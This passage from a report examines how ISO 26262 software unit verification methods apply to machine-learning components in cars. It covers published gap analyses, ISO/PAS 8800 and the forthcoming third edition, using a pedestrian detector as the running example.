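| Formal verification | Clause 8, Table 9 | Clause 9, Table 7 | Met only under a new reading |
| Requirements-based tests | Clause 9, Table 10 | Clause 9, Table 7 | Met only under a new reading |
| Comparison of model and code | Clause 9, Table 10 | Clause 9, Table 7 | Met unchanged |
| Deriving test cases | Clause 9, Table 11 | Clause 9, Table 8 | Met only under a new reading |
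| Structural coverage | Clause 9, Table 12 | Clause 9, Table 9 | Met, but shows nothing about learned behaviour |

The new edition changes the arrangement more than the substance. Clause 9 was renamed from "Software unit testing" to "Software unit verification", according to the contents list in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. It now covers both reviews and tests of a unit.

**Coding guidelines and design principles.** The coding guidelines cover topics such as low complexity, strong typing and naming conventions. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends all eight topics that predate the 2018 edition. That edition added concurrency (several parts of a program running at once), according to the table reproduced by Black Duck, a vendor of code-analysis tools. Salay and Czarnecki consider the eight older topics and the design principles not directly relevant to a trained model. But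 a programmer can follow both sets of rules when writing the car's inference code, which runs the model.

One proposal to make up for the missing readability would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe). It is useful to consider this choice early, but a developer of a pedestrian detector will usually justify a less interpretable model by saying that the interpretable ones perform worse.

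Walk-through and inspection both need a person who can follow the implementation. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer who could follow a pedestrian detector's reasoning would spot bad logic even without a specification, because everybody knows what a pedestrian looks like. Reviewers can't read a neural network's weights, so they also lose the best available substitute for a specification.

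**Formal verification** remains possible, but for a camera network it is limited to properties such as local robustness.

Testers can use **requirements-based tests** for whatever the partial specification covers, such as checking that the detector never labels an object 9 feet tall as a pedestrian. The 2011 text of ISO 26262 also requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki infer from this that, at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. A requirement that sets a rate, such as HLR-21, avoids this problem.

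They would also have developers analyse why each test passed or failed. This matters for the detector that responds to zebra crossings, because it finds the people in most test images for the wrong reason. A related proposal requires every feature the model uses to be causally connected to the output. The stripes would fail that requirement if an explanation tool revealed them.

**Deriving test cases.** Part 6 lists four methods: analysing the requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values, and error guessing, in which testers use experience to choose inputs likely to cause trouble. Salay and Czarnecki judge all four directly applicable, given a partial specification, and would use them to plan the training data as well as the tests. Equivalence classes are less applicable than they suggest, because a network that is right about one photograph in a class can be wrong about another. Error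 guessing still works best, since a tester who suspects that wheelchairs at dusk are a problem can photograph some and test the network on them.

Back-to-back testing runs an executable model and the program derived from it on the same inputs and compares the results. Salay and Czarnecki rule it out for machine learning. However, developers can compare the trained network with the program installed in the car, and Radlak and colleagues include this test.

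**Structural coverage.** In August 2018, Salay and Czarnecki expected measures such as neuron coverage to serve the purpose of code coverage. Later experiments have given that expectation little support, but their amendment to the clause is still sensible. Tests that teams add to raise coverage would have to meet the data requirements, which should exclude the blank white driving scenes that some coverage-driven tools produced.

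The requirements for **error detection and handling** transfer best to neural networks. Engineers can add range checks, external monitors and redundancy to a network as easily as to a conventional program. Salay and colleagues think more or better training data alone is unlikely to reduce errors enough for a high ASIL, so they would make such measures compulsory.

### Later gap analyses

*Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) starts from the same list of 34 unit-level methods. Part 6 highly recommends 27 of them at ASIL D, and seven of those 27 need adapting for machine learning. The researchers sent the list to two functional safety experts and then interviewed each one. For inspection, the experts suggested examining the training tools and the network's architecture instead of the network itself. For branch coverage and MC/DC, the experts considered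 current tools sufficient, but the researchers concluded that full branch coverage of a network is irrelevant and that what matters is how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

Two interviews are a small basis for changing a standard. The advice on inspection also replaces checking the product with checking the process, which is what the FAA dislikes about the draft aviation standard.

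To determine where the evidence about a network would go, Radlak and colleagues assigned machine-learning activities to the work products in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, using automated lane keeping as their example. They placed the dataset requirements with the software safety requirements and the frozen network with the unit design.

Some of the existing documents suit networks well. Part 6 already calls for an analysis of dependent failures, which defeat two supposedly separate safeguards. In the lane-keeping example, this analysis shows that the second set of labels was made by shifting the first by a constant amount, and that two networks share one camera. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal either problem.

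The scheme's weakness is that a developer can fill in every document without showing that the network is good enough. Radlak and colleagues leave pass marks out of their proposal, which they call preliminary. They also report that Salay and colleagues found 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques usable or adaptable. That is hard to reconcile with Salay and colleagues' own paper, which says about 40% of the techniques don't apply, whatever the degree of recommendation.

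*Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) surveyed techniques from machine-learning research and matched them to the phases of the V-model. It found individual techniques that could raise confidence in a network, but little guidance on using them to support a standard such as ISO 26262.

All of these analyses keep the standard's framework and try to fit machine learning into it, and the more detailed ones move much of the effort from the code to the data, the training and the tests. They disagree about where to begin, with Henriksson and colleagues treating the network as a software unit and Radlak and colleagues starting with the definition of the whole vehicle function. The earlier start has a practical advantage, because a team that decides late to run two different networks may find that the car's computer can run only one.

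### ISO/PAS 8800 and the third edition

Some of the detector's errors may fall outside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions and excludes the system's nominal performance. A detector that misses a man in a dark coat may have no fault that an engineer could repair. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its sensors or algorithms aren't good enough. However, Salay and Czarnecki say that ISO 21448 addresses these limitations at the vehicle level and sets no requirements for developing the software.

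ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to artificial intelligence. It appeared in December 2024, according to the engineering-software company Ansys, as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. Its scope statement covers safety requirements, data quality, architecture, tools, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. These topics include most of what the gap analyses had asked for.

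*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. For the pedestrian detector, the standard assumes that somebody has already derived the 99.9% in HLR-21 from SG-2. The paper says this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver takes over on request.

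ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't appear to tie methods to ASILs. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) found no such link in the draft, and CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) reports the same about the published version. CARIAD is Volkswagen's software company and employs Gracic and Pawelke, so the two readings are not independent. Torc, a self-driving truck company, complains in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) that current standards mention machine learning safety without prescribing specific techniques.

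Iyenghar and colleagues propose their own way to link test methods to ASILs. They add three phases to the development process for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase has to achieve properties such as robustness and interpretability. They rate test methods by how effectively the methods establish those properties, following IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. More effective methods support a higher ASIL.

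CARIAD reports that development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme, and one developer there says it exposed gaps in a model's data. But CARIAD is describing its own method and gives no measurements. The scheme also covers only ASIL A and B. Its value depends on the effectiveness ratings, and the evidence would not support a high rating for methods such as neuron coverage.

ISO is revising ISO 26262. Work on the new Part 6 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a page from the German standards body DIN. Earlier that year, the certification company UL predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* that the third edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and appear in 2027. It also expected the annex on software configuration to cover the configuration of machine learning.

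As of June 2026, ISO's page for the new Part 6 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* listed a draft that national standards bodies were reviewing and could still change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026) still treats the 2018 edition as the baseline for production vehicles.
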